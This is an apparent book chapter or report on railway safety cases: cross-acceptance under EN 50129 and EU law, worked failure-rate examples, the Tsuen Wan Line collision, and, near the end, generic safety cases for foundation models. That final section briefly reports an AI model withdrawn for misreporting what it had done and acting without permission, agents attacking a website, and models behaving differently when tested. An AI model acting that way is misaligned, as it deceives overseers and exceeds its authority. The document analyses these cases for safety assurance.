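The 2018 edition, which superseded the guide, has no clause on comparing two environments. The guide and the definition in the standard are compatible if "further assessment" means reassessing what the first assessor has already judged. Someone must still assess the differences between the environments, because the first assessor did not.

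### Mutual recognition in EU law

The binding rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, which sets out a common safety method for changes to the railway. The organisation responsible for a change, called the proposer, can be an infrastructure manager, a train operator or, in some cases, a manufacturer. The proposer assesses the risks. If the change is significant, an independent assessment body then examines both the results and how the proposer applied the method.

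Under Article 15(5), if a system has already been accepted under this method, a second assessment body may not call the first safety assessment report into question, provided that the proposer demonstrates two things. The system must operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and the two cases must use equivalent risk acceptance criteria.

For the signal actuator, the second body could not demand a new hazard analysis merely because it prefers another technique, or reopen the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each channel. It could still ask whether the conditions really are the same. It could also examine everything outside the accepted device, such as the new country's interlocking. Other paragraphs of Article 15 restrict other parties:

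| Party | Rule |
|---|---|
| National safety authority | It may request additional checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk |
| Notified body, where a European specification requires the risk assessment | It must accept the proposer's declaration that the risks are under control, unless it justifies and documents its doubts |
| Proposer | It decides how to take the assessment report into account, and must justify any disagreement in writing |

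The regulation doesn't define the word "same" in Article 15(5). Taken literally, the article would hardly ever apply across a border, because no two countries have the same climate. It is more workable to compare the new railway with the limits stated in the accepted safety case. If the first authority accepted the actuator for −25 °C to +55 °C, any site within that range would then count as the same, though a cautious assessment body might disagree.

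If the conditions differ, the proposer can instead use the accepted system as a reference system under Annex I, which requires only *similar* functions, interfaces and conditions. The reference system must be proven in use and must still qualify for approval in the country of the new project. The proposer may then limit hazard identification to checking that the reference is relevant and finding the deviations from it. For each deviation, the proposer shows that the new system is at least as safe, or adds safety measures. This resembles the comparison in the withdrawn guide, but it has the force of law. The option does not work for a brand-new product, because nobody has used the product yet.

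The second condition, equivalent criteria, can also be hard to meet. EN 50129 leaves risk acceptance criteria to national or international law. The 2015 amendment introduced common terms, for example "highly improbable" for a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, so countries that use these terms can easily compare their targets. The comparison is harder when the first country relied on one of its own rules. The European Commission allows proposers to treat notified national rules as codes of practice, and a hazard controlled by a suitable code of practice counts as acceptable without further analysis. If the second country lacks that rule, the hazard is no longer shown to be acceptable, and there is no earlier analysis to use instead.

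### Planning the first assessment for export

A supplier can lose the benefit of Article 15(5) before it has a second customer. If nobody intends to seek mutual recognition, Article 12 still requires the assessment body to be competent, independent and impartial, but the safety authority can agree to relax the other requirements. This may make the first project cheaper, but the resulting report is a poor basis for acceptance in a second country. The supplier should therefore raise the question of mutual recognition before the first customer appoints an assessment body.

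The report may also come from the wrong kind of assessor. The safety consultancy Risktec's article *CSM-RA and EN 50126* explains that railways must apply the common safety method, while product suppliers usually follow EN 50126 instead. Risktec considers the independent safety assessor's task of judging fitness for use more demanding than the assessment body's task of examining the process and its results. The common safety method also has no guidance on generic products and does not require a safety case.

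Risktec cites the British specification for signalling, under which complying with EN 50126 and, where applicable, its companion standards is one way to comply fully with the common safety method. But Article 15(5) protects a safety assessment report made under the regulation, so a supplier that plans to export should make sure that the first assessment satisfies both the standards and the regulation.

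The report's layout also matters, because a second assessment body that can't find the limits of use will ask for them again. ERA's *Harmonised template for the AsBo safety assessment report* (2023) puts the same information in the same sections of every report to make mutual recognition easier.

Some of these rules may change. *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish Transport Agency, 2026) describes a committee meeting on 24 June 2026 at which the Commission presented a draft mandate for the EU's railway agency to review all the common safety methods. The aims include simpler rules and more consistent application across member states.

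### The signal actuator in a second country

Suppose that country A has accepted the signal actuator and that a railway in country B wants to buy it. The countries and figures are invented. The supplier compares the two environments and finds three differences that matter:

| Difference | Country A | Country B | Does the old evidence stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | −25 °C | −40 °C | Only down to −25 °C |
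| Maintainer tests the surge protector | Every three months | Every six months | The method stands, but the result needs recalculating |
| Rule for a dark signal | Drivers must stop | Drivers may pass at up to 40 km/h, ready to stop | Yes for the green lamp, no for the red lamp |

Country B's authority need not reassess the quality management report, the software validation or the two-channel architecture, because none of them depends on these differences.

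Annex A requires the hazard analysis to consider failures caused by environmental conditions, and country A's analysis covered temperatures only down to −25 °C. The supplier could require a heated cabinet, but a failed heater would chill both channels at once. The condition would therefore have to include a sensor that switches the signal to red when the cabinet gets too cold, which would stop trains on the coldest nights of the year.

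It is probably better to test the actuator at −40 °C. The tests have to show that the self-test still finds the faults it should, and the supplier has to estimate how the cold affects the failure rate. If the cold doubles the failure rate of each channel, the combined rate with hourly self-tests rises from 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to four times as much:

2 × (2 × 10⁻⁵)² × 0.5 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The target is 10⁻⁹, so the actuator still meets it.

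**Maintenance.** The self-test runs automatically, and country B's interlocking can trigger it as often as country A's. But the cabinet also contains a surge protector, which the self-test can't check, so an application condition requires the maintainer to test it. Suppose that the protector fails once in a million hours, and that surges strong enough to make both channels fail dangerously arrive at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 380 years. If T is the time between two tests, a failed protector goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, and surges contribute:

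10⁻⁶ × T/2 × 3 × 10⁻⁷

This gives 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for tests every three months and 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for tests every six months. Looked at separately, the longer interval is acceptable and so is the cold. Together they are not:

| Temperature | Protector test | Both channels fail | Surge | Total per hour | Target of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to −25 °C | 3 months | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | met |
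| Down to −40 °C | 3 months | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | met |
| Down to −25 °C | 6 months | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | met |
| Down to −40 °C | 6 months | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁹ | missed |

An assessor who checks the differences one at a time would approve both and miss the problem, so the supplier has to recalculate the total for the new environment as a whole. Country B could then test the protector every five months, or fit one that reports its own failure to the interlocking. Neither option requires changing the actuator.

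In country A, a signal with a failed red lamp is only a nuisance, because drivers have to stop at a dark signal. The first hazard analysis relied on this rule and did not examine the failure further. In country B, a driver may pass the dark signal and meet a train on the track beyond. The duty holder has to set a tolerable rate for this new hazard, and the supplier has no evidence that the product meets it, even if the first safety case was thorough.

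Country B's interlocking could deal with the hazard by keeping the previous signal at red whenever the actuator reports that no current flows through the red lamp. Maintainers in country A used this report only to know when to replace a lamp, but in country B the reporting function would have a SIL. If the supplier developed the reporting function to that SIL from the start, the remaining work belongs in country B's generic application safety case for the interlocking. Otherwise the supplier has to modify the actuator, and country A's acceptance no longer covers the whole device.

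The interlocking itself would be much harder to transfer than the actuator, which only a few national rules affect. According to a note in clause 8.1, the generic part of an electronic interlocking typically includes the signalling principles. Most of these are rules of one country's railway, so an authority in a second country might find many differences like the dark signal.

### What happened in two real transfers

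An unusually thorough investigation documented the transfer in the Cambrian project. The British assessor never saw an independent assessment of the French version of GEST, so there was nothing to cross-accept in the sense of clause 8.1. Ansaldo STS then changed the memory in the French version, which made the analysis of differences between the two versions outdated.

A comparison of two environments therefore needs version numbers, and somebody has to tell the second user about later changes in the first country. Annex I of the regulation partly covers this. When somebody reports an inadequate safety measure, the organisation responsible for the measure must inform all affected parties, including known users of the same measure in other systems. This duty might not have helped on the Cambrian lines, because Ansaldo STS made the French change for convenience and may never have regarded the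 old memory as inadequate.

For time and cost, the best-known example is the European Train Control System (ETCS), whose on-board equipment suppliers sell across Europe. Railway Supply's *The cost of retrofitting trains with ETCS has doubled* gives these costs for EU countries:

| Work | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Installing ETCS | €450,000 | €900,000 |
| Upgrading existing equipment | €200,000 | €400,000 |

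Certification can take up to four years, and differing national requirements prevent suppliers from reusing certified solutions. Railway Supply also attributes the doubling of retrofit costs since 2018 to low competition, inflation and a shortage of skilled staff. National differences alone are unlikely to explain the doubling, because they already existed in 2018. They better explain why certification can take four years, which would be hard to understand if a second country accepted the first country's assessment unchanged. The figures cover retrofits in general, so they don't show how much was spent on repeated assessment.

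### Do national rules defeat cross-acceptance?

In *Costs and risks of ETCS trackside projects*, a presentation for the supplier Hitachi Rail, Löffler (2026) lists safety approval among the tasks that suppliers have to repeat for each country, along with engineering, testing and tender specifications. He argues that ETCS projects become expensive when somebody adds complexity without harmonising it, and that preventing national deviations is the fastest way to cut costs. *57th meeting of the Network of Representative Bodies* (2026), by the passenger operators' association ALLRAIL, describes fragmented national operating and safety rules as a significant barrier to cross-border services. The EU's transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, told that meeting that he fully agreed with replacing 27 national approaches with greater harmonisation.

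Article 15(5) protects the assessment of the *same* system under the *same* conditions. If a national rule forces the supplier to build a variant, the second assessment body is looking at a different system and may ask new questions. A country can therefore comply with the article and still make every supplier redo much of the work. The *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025), from EIM, the association of European infrastructure managers, argues that another regulation on safety methods would not solve this and that the EU has to target the national rules. It also calls for assessment bodies to harmonise their methods.

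*Cost of Non-Standardisation* (2026), from the infrastructure managers' association EIM, acknowledges that authorities add national layers during authorisation or safety assessment, but it also blames manufacturers for developing products project by project and points to the partial use of the functions in the European specifications. A supplier that builds a new variant for every customer has no generic product for another authority to accept, whatever the law provides. EIM also wants to protect the investments of railways that adopted the European system early, which limits how quickly anyone can remove old variants.

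Each side has an interest in where the blame falls, and neither breaks down the costs by cause. The actuator example suggests that both are partly right. National rules would probably prevent cross-acceptance of a whole interlocking, but most of the actuator's evidence would still be valid, provided that the supplier kept country A's rules out of the design. Some of the rules also protect people. For example, a second authority that ignored its own rule for dark signals to speed up acceptance would put trains at risk.

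Country B could also change the rule so that its drivers had to stop at every dark signal. It could then accept the actuator's evidence on the red lamp as it stands, but it would have to retrain its drivers and would have more delays whenever a lamp fails. No railway would do this for one actuator, but a country that expects to buy most of its signalling from abroad for the next 30 years might.

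## Reassessing after a modification

Country A accepted the signal actuator with a particular processor in each channel. If the chip's manufacturer later stopped making it, the actuator's supplier would have to fit a different one. The purchasing department would request the change for reasons unrelated to safety, but the failure rate in the safety case would still be that of the old chip.

Replacing the chip is a modification, a change to the product itself or to its use beyond the limits that the safety case covers. Configuration stays within those limits. For example, selecting a permitted lamp type configures the actuator, but connecting a lamp that is not on the permitted list modifies it, even if the engineer uses the same menu for both.

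### The procedure in clause 8.3

Clause 8.3 of the 2018 edition, in the NEN text, sets out the following procedure:

1. The organisation assesses every change request for its effect on safety, by reference to the relevant part of the safety documentation.
2. If the change could affect the safety of the system, of associated systems or of the environment, engineers repeat the appropriate part of the life cycle.
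3. They apply the same criteria for quality management, safety management and technical safety as for a new design.
4. They update the safety case and all other relevant documents, or supplement them with new ones.

For the new processor, the hazards and the target rate stay the same, so work restarts at phase 6, design and implementation. The engineers need a new failure rate, evidence that the self-test finds the new chip's faults, and a new analysis of whether the two channels are independent. Validation follows, with the same independence as for the original device. The supplier must also update the safety plan and the hazard log, and issue a new release note with the safety case.

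The first step deserves the most care, because a verdict of "no effect on safety" ends the procedure. Even adding a language to the actuator's maintenance display could affect safety. If the longer texts overwrite memory that the self-test uses, the actuator may stop finding faults. An assessor can challenge the verdict only if the engineer has recorded the reason for it, for example that the display has its own processor and memory. Clause 5.3.2 recommends structuring the documents so that engineers can easily trace the effects of a change.

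The clause requires that the change does not "unacceptably reduce the level of safety", so the modified system need not be as safe as the old one, and a supplier may use up some of its safety margin.

### A processor that passes and a station that fails

The new processor raises each channel's dangerous failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With hourly self-tests, the combined rate rises ninefold:

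(3 × 10⁻⁵)² × (0.5 + 0.5) = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is still below the target of 10⁻⁹, so the product passes. But the longest permissible interval between self-tests falls from ten hours to about 67 minutes, and the longest permissible period without power falls in proportion, from about twelve weeks to nine days. A mountain line that switches its signals off for a month each winter no longer complies with the second limit.

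Now take station 7, whose old interlocking can send a self-test command only every two hours. It couldn't meet condition ACT-01, which requires a test every 30 minutes, so its engineers justified an exception in the station's own safety case. With an average detection time of one hour, the combined rate was 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the duty holder accepted it. With the new processor, the same exception gives:

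(3 × 10⁻⁵)² × (1 + 1) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Station 7 therefore misses the target even though the product has passed its own reassessment. The supplier may not know about the exception, and the station's engineers may see only a reissued certificate for a familiar device.

Other stations can fail for different reasons. The table uses the earlier figures for surges and for a station with 20 signals.

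| Calculation | Old processor | New processor | Limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, hourly self-test | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹, met |
| Station 7, detection time of one hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹, missed |
| Country A, hourly self-test, with surges | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.23 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹, missed |
| 20 signals together, hourly self-test | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸, missed |

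Testing every 30 minutes, as ACT-01 requires, halves the part of the rate that comes from the two channels. The rate for Country A is then 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within its limit again. The 20 signals reach 9 × 10⁻⁹, which leaves only 10⁻⁹ for the interlocking and everything else.

### Following the change to every station

A new version can affect every safety case that relies on the product, so the check has to follow the same path as the application conditions:

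1. The supplier issues the new version with its own version number, and marks every condition that is new or altered.
2. The supplier of the generic interlocking checks whether its evidence still closes those conditions. It repeats the affected tests and passes on what it cannot close.
3. Each station compares the new conditions and failure rates with its own safety case, including any exceptions.
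4. The maintainer receives the changed instructions before the first new part arrives.

The last step is easy to miss because new versions often reach a station as spare parts. If each channel has its own circuit board, a technician at station 7 might replace one broken board with one of the new version. The combined rate is then 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the signal still meets its target. When someone replaces the second board, perhaps years later, the signal misses its target, although the repair looks the same as the first.

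The station's monitoring plan also needs a new figure. With the new boards, the maintainer should expect about 10.5 dangerous failures a year across the 40 channels, instead of 3.5. Ten failures in a year used to be a reason to call the supplier but is now normal.

Clause 8.3 doesn't require the supplier to tell its customers about a new version, but a purchase contract can. To do this, the supplier needs a list of the stations and the version installed at each. It also helps if stations report their exceptions to the supplier. With those reports, the supplier could have warned station 7 before shipping the first board.

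A station with enough old boards need not install a new version, because the old safety case still covers those boards. This does not apply if the supplier made the change to correct a dangerous fault. In that case, the old safety case was wrong, and stations that keep the old version are at risk.

### Two editions in one system

The 2018 edition does not apply to equipment that railways had accepted before the standard was created, but it recommends applying the standard to modifications and extensions of that equipment as far as reasonably practicable. The scope clause of the 2026 edition, in the text published by BSI, moves the cut-off to 31 May 2029, the date by which conflicting standards must be withdrawn. A railway that accepts the actuator under the 2018 edition in 2028 therefore doesn't necessarily have to reassess it under the new edition a year later.

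If the supplier replaces the processor in 2031, the 2026 edition applies to this modification as far as reasonably practicable, while the lamp circuits and the power supply keep their evidence from the 2018 edition. According to a note in the new scope clause, it may then be impossible to declare the whole system compliant with a single edition.

This is a sensible compromise, since repeating the analysis of an unchanged lamp circuit would cost money without making the signal safer. But the old and new parts could each comply with their own edition and still fail when combined. For example, the new processor may draw more current than the old power supply was designed for. The supplier should still analyse the actuator as a whole, and state in the safety case which edition covers which part.

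### When a change is significant under EU law

Clause 8.3 applies to every change request. Regulation 402/2013, the EU's common safety method, has a separate test in Article 4 that determines whether a change needs the regulation's full risk management process. If a notified national rule defines which changes are significant, the proposer follows that rule. Otherwise it first asks whether the change affects safety at all, and if so, judges its significance by six criteria:

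| Criterion | Question | New processor in the actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | What is the credible worst case, considering barriers outside the system? | A collision |
| Novelty | Is the change new to the railway sector or to this organisation? | Hardly, if the supplier already uses similar chips |
| Complexity | How complex is the change? | Moderate, because hardware and compiled software both change |
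| Monitoring | Can the organisation monitor the change throughout the system's life and intervene? | Yes, through the self-tests |
| Reversibility | Can it return to the old system? | Only while old boards are available |
| Additionality | What do recent safety-related changes add up to, if nobody judged them significant? | Depends on the actuator's history |

The regulation leaves the decision to expert judgement and provides no scores or weights. Two competent engineers could disagree about the processor, one pointing to the possible collision and the other to the familiar technology. The proposer also has a financial interest in the decision, because a change judged significant costs more.

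The consequences depend on the answer:

- If the change has no effect on safety, the proposer need not apply the regulation's risk management process.
- If it affects safety but is not significant, the proposer must keep documents that justify this decision, and manages the change under its own safety procedures.
- If it is significant, the proposer must carry out the full process, including the independent assessment.

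None of these answers replaces the assessment under clause 8.3. An insignificant change in the legal sense can still invalidate a failure rate.

Additionality prevents a proposer from splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose the supplier makes three changes in four years, each of which raises the failure rate of both channels by half. With hourly self-tests, the combined rate goes from 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, then to 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the third change takes the actuator past its target, to 1.14 × 10⁻⁹.

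### The collision on the Tsuen Wan Line

Two empty trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong at 02:44 on 18 March 2019, during an exercise with a new signalling system. The government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated and traced the cause to a software change from July 2017. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) also explains why later checks missed the error.

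The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, normally supplied each area with two zone controllers, computers that calculate how far each train may go and keep trains apart. The second controller holds the same data as the first and can take over at once. The operator, MTR, had asked for a third in case both failed. If the third received all the same data, corrupt data that had stopped the first two could stop it as well. The design therefore required it to receive only part of the data and rebuild the rest itself.

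MTR's own inquiry forms an annex to Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019). Until June 2017, according to this inquiry, the software copied everything to the third controller. The contractor noticed the departure from the design and changed the software the following month. The data it stopped copying included the conflict zone data, which prevent two trains from using crossing routes at the same time. The inquiry found three errors in the change:

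- The contractor's development documents did not mention that the software no longer copied these data.
- The new code failed to rebuild them in the third controller.
- The software let the third controller take charge without them.

On the night of the collision, staff switched off the first two controllers to practise for such a failure in the rush hour, with 34 trains on the line. The third controller took over and sent two trains onto the same crossover. One driver applied the emergency brake, but his train still hit the other at 19 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

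Several checks could have caught the error:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Design and change documents | They listed other data that the software should not copy, but not the conflict zone data |
| Risk assessment | It did not fully cover the third controller |
| Simulation and site tests | The contractor tested the switch to the third controller, but did not fully test conflicting routes with it in charge |
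| Extra software checks from October 2018 | They did not find the error |
| Independent software audit | The contractor's side did not complete it in February 2019 as planned |
| Independent safety assessor | MTR had limited the assessor's remit to safety in passenger service, which excluded exercises |

EMSD thinks the audit might have found the error, but its consultants doubted this. The missing simulation would more likely have found it, since investigators later reproduced the collision on a simulator with the same software.

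The contractor had left out some simulations because all three controllers had the same hardware and software, which it had already tested. Generic safety cases rely on similar reasoning. But after July 2017 the third controller had to rebuild data that the other two exchanged, so testing the common functions on those two no longer showed that the third was safe. An impact analysis should have identified which safety functions used the data that the software no longer copied. A simple start-up check preventing a controller from taking control without conflict zone data would also have helped, because the trains would have remained stationary.

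### What the reports say about assurance

The investigators disagreed about how far MTR could trust the contractor's documents. WSP, an engineering consultancy that advised MTR's inquiry, thought the exercise was justified because the contractor had supplied a specific application safety case, later amended by a memo. From October 2018, the contractor's safety documents no longer limited the number of trains or the distance between them. TPD System Asia, a consultancy working for EMSD, found the safety case and certificate for the exercise unclear and untraceable. It also considered the safety analysis incomplete because of the third controller, and concluded that the documents did not comply with EN 50129.

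The assessor had already reported weaknesses in the contractor's safety assurance in October 2018. In February and March 2019, it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully complied with the recognised standards, and that the chance of an unsafe event was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the exercises. Nobody had explicitly told MTR to stop them, and the assessor later confirmed that it had found no specific condition that required MTR to do so.

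MTR therefore had documents that permitted the exercise, as WSP argued, but the assessor had warned about the process that produced them. Those warnings were a good reason to ask for more evidence before running 34 trains. In its announcement of the findings, EMSD (2019) said that MTR should not rely too heavily on the contractor, particularly with a non-standard design.

Felix Schmid, a railway professor who advised EMSD, pointed to the combination of two major changes, a new radio-based control system on a working railway and a third controller. Those involved had not realised how critical this combination was. EU law did not apply in Hong Kong, but its criteria of novelty and complexity would have drawn attention to the same problem.

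After the collision, MTR promised to extend the assessor's remit to site tests with trains, and to set up a joint safety committee with the contractor to manage these tests.

### Security patches

The contractor on the Tsuen Wan Line had time to analyse its change properly. A supplier that learns of a security weakness may not have that time, because an attacker can exploit the weakness while engineers are still validating the patch.

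Suppose someone discovers that an attacker could send false commands through the actuator's maintenance socket. The supplier writes a patch in two days and needs six weeks to validate it. Technicians then install it at two stations a week, so the last of 30 stations receives it after about 21 weeks. Skipping the validation would save six weeks, but both channels would receive the same patch, so a mistake in it could make both fail together.

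Clause 8.3 of the 2018 edition contains no exception for urgent changes. The introduction to the 2026 edition leaves cybersecurity requirements to other standards and names CLC/TS 50701:2023 as the document for railways. A supplier therefore has to reconcile two sets of requirements, and much of this work is possible before the first patch:

- It can put security functions into a separate device, such as a firewall between the network and the interlocking. As with the network switch, a faulty patch then only delays trains, provided that the actuator detects every dangerous effect on the messages.
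- It can automate its tests and agree with the assessor in advance which ones each type of patch needs.
- It can validate the patch once for the generic product, so that stations only have to check the version, the conditions and their own exceptions.

Until the patch arrives, measures such as locking the cabinets and disabling the maintenance socket can protect the station. These measures are also modifications. If technicians use the socket to run the full self-test after a repair, disabling it prevents them from complying with condition ACT-03 unless they have another way to run the test.

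Planning a correction can also make people forget the risk in the meantime. International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review* describes a case of this that did not involve security. Siemens and MTR had found a solution to a problem with new signalling and considered it temporarily resolved, so they took no further action at that stage. The investigation panel concluded that the change request should have included a full investigation with a statement of probability and impact, which would have alerted senior staff. A request for a security patch should likewise state how likely an attack is before the patch arrives, what the attack could do, and who has accepted that risk.

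## Writing a generic safety case for a foundation model

The supplier of the signal actuator at least knows that its device will switch a red and a green lamp. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which others build applications, knows far less about how customers will use its product. One customer may use the model to answer patients' questions, and another may use it to rewrite a bank's software. This section calls the developer the provider, and an organisation that builds the model into an application an integrator.

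Integrators have much the same reason as railways to want a generic safety case. They can't repeat the provider's analysis for each application, because the provider does not share the training data and often runs the model on its own servers.

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) described sixteen arguments that a developer could combine, and rated each on how soon someone could make it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggested that developers argue that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous systems, developers would have to rely on safeguards or show that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

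By March 2025, twelve companies had published policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Like the research of 2024, these policies mainly help developers make their own decisions. An integrator instead needs a safety case that lists what the integrator still has to do.

### The six parts for a model

The table covers the six parts of a safety case that EN 50129 (2018 edition) prescribes. A gap is one of effort if known methods would close it, and one of principle if nobody has such a method yet.

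| Part | What a provider could supply today | What is missing | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | Model name and version, input and output formats, available tools | A frozen configuration, including hidden instructions and filters, and a specification of correct output | Effort for the configuration, principle for the specification |
| 2. Quality management report | Records of data checks, audits and staff roles | Access to these records for an outside assessor | Effort |
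| 3. Safety management report | Risk assessments, internal safety reviews, incident reports | An independent assessor, and a hazard log that covers ordinary applications | Effort, except for hazards that depend on an unknown application |
| 4. Technical safety report | Results of capability tests and of simulated attacks | An explanation, from the design, of why dangerous outputs are rare | Principle |
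| 5. Related safety cases | A list of bought-in software, data and cloud services | Safety cases for the ones that matter, with their application conditions | Effort |
| 6. Conclusion | A narrow claim about certain kinds of misuse | The claim that the model is adequately safe if integrators meet its conditions | Principle, because it depends on part 4 |

The second and third parts are the easiest to write. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, which could serve the same purpose as ISO 9001 does for the actuator.

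Part 1 is hard to write for a foundation model because nobody can write down the correct answer to every request the model might receive, whereas a short specification is enough to define when the green lamp should be lit. A provider can avoid this problem by defining a narrower function, such as translating German manuals into English. This is reasonable, but the provider is then writing a generic application safety case for a translation service, which no longer covers the model itself.

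Part 4 is difficult because a model can give a wrong answer while all its hardware works perfectly. In Annex A's terms, this is a systematic failure because it comes from how the provider trained the model, not from a broken component. It is still systematic when random sampling varies the model's answers. Calculated failure rates don't cover systematic failures, and there is no list of prescribed methods for training a foundation model like the one for each SIL.

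Understanding the model's internal workings might one day fill the gap, but for now a provider has mostly test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering, mentions research on how such an understanding could inform a safety case.

### Process, capability and safeguards

If a provider cannot support the broad conclusion, it might still make narrower claims, such as that it followed a sound process, that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards hold. Some of these claims depend on the application more than others.

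A developer can make a claim about its process without specifying an application, just as the actuator's supplier can describe its quality system without knowing the station. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

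The practices themselves are quite concrete. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of them:

- Developers clean up training tasks so that a model earns no reward for cheating.
- They store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and can pause the run before harm occurs.

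An assessor could check most of this today, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment, the part that concerns integrators.

It's also unclear how much evidence a good process provides about the finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking for permission (quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz). The developer was the same, and presumably much of the process was too. OpenAI found the problem by testing the model. A railway supplier that had followed the methods for its SIL would not expect the next version to be worse.

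The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability hardly depends on the application. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a reusable structure for arguing this about cyberattacks. The provider's testers must give the model every tool and kind of help that an integrator could add, or the claim holds only for integrators who add nothing. The argument also stops being valid as models improve. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could hardly use it for models of that strength.

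Even if the claim is true, it may not cover the risk the integrator needs to assess. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The derailment near Santiago de Compostela, which killed 80 people, falls far below that threshold. OpenAI says that its safety measures also address smaller harms, but proof that a model can't help build a weapon doesn't show how often the model will write points 32 instead of 23 for station 4.

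Claims about safeguards depend most on the application. A filter on the provider's servers protects every application that uses those servers, but not one that runs a downloaded copy of the model. The outputs that need blocking also vary by application. Advice to double a dose may be right for one patient and fatal for another, and no filter can distinguish these cases without the patient's records. A provider can therefore state how many requests from a given test set its filter blocks, but not that the filter makes a pharmacy's software safe.

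According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies heavily during training on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. As models gain broader access, it relies more on their alignment, meaning that they act as intended, and on controls in the surrounding system. An integrator doesn't receive the training sandbox with the model, so it has to build its own if its safety argument needs one.

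### What failure-free tests can prove

Since so much rests on testing, it matters what a perfect test record is worth. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

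The same bound holds for hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant rate. Three million failure-free hours therefore support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a thousand times the actuator's target of 10⁻⁹.

| Rate to prove, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With a million copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 30 hours |
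| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 125 days |

The last column is impossible for an actuator to achieve but possible for a popular model. In theory, a provider with enough computers could reach 10⁻⁹ in about four months. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and the count restarts with every new version. Mowshowitz points out that less than a month separated GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's decision about its successor.

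Computing power is probably the smaller obstacle, though, because the bound also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet with a language model.

The bound assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they catch only a share c of the failures, the bound becomes 3 / (c × n), so missing half of them doubles it. The tests put no limit on the rate of any type of error that graders never notice.

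The trials also have to be independent. A tester who asks 1,000 questions 1,000 times each gets a million answers, but if the model's failures depend on the question, the sample size is 1,000. The bound is then three in a thousand questions rather than three in a million.

Finally, the result applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the requests in service are of a kind that the testers never thought of. The model might fail on all of them, so the tests cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 1%, however long they run. An attacker will look for that 1%. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case none of the test inputs represent real use. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often this happens and set thresholds at which they stop.

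### Putting the check outside the model

Engineers can treat the model as an untrusted black box, like the network switch at station 4, and rely on something else to catch its dangerous outputs. The provider then needs to prove very little about the model, but the application needs a check that doesn't depend on the model and a fallback state that is actually safe.

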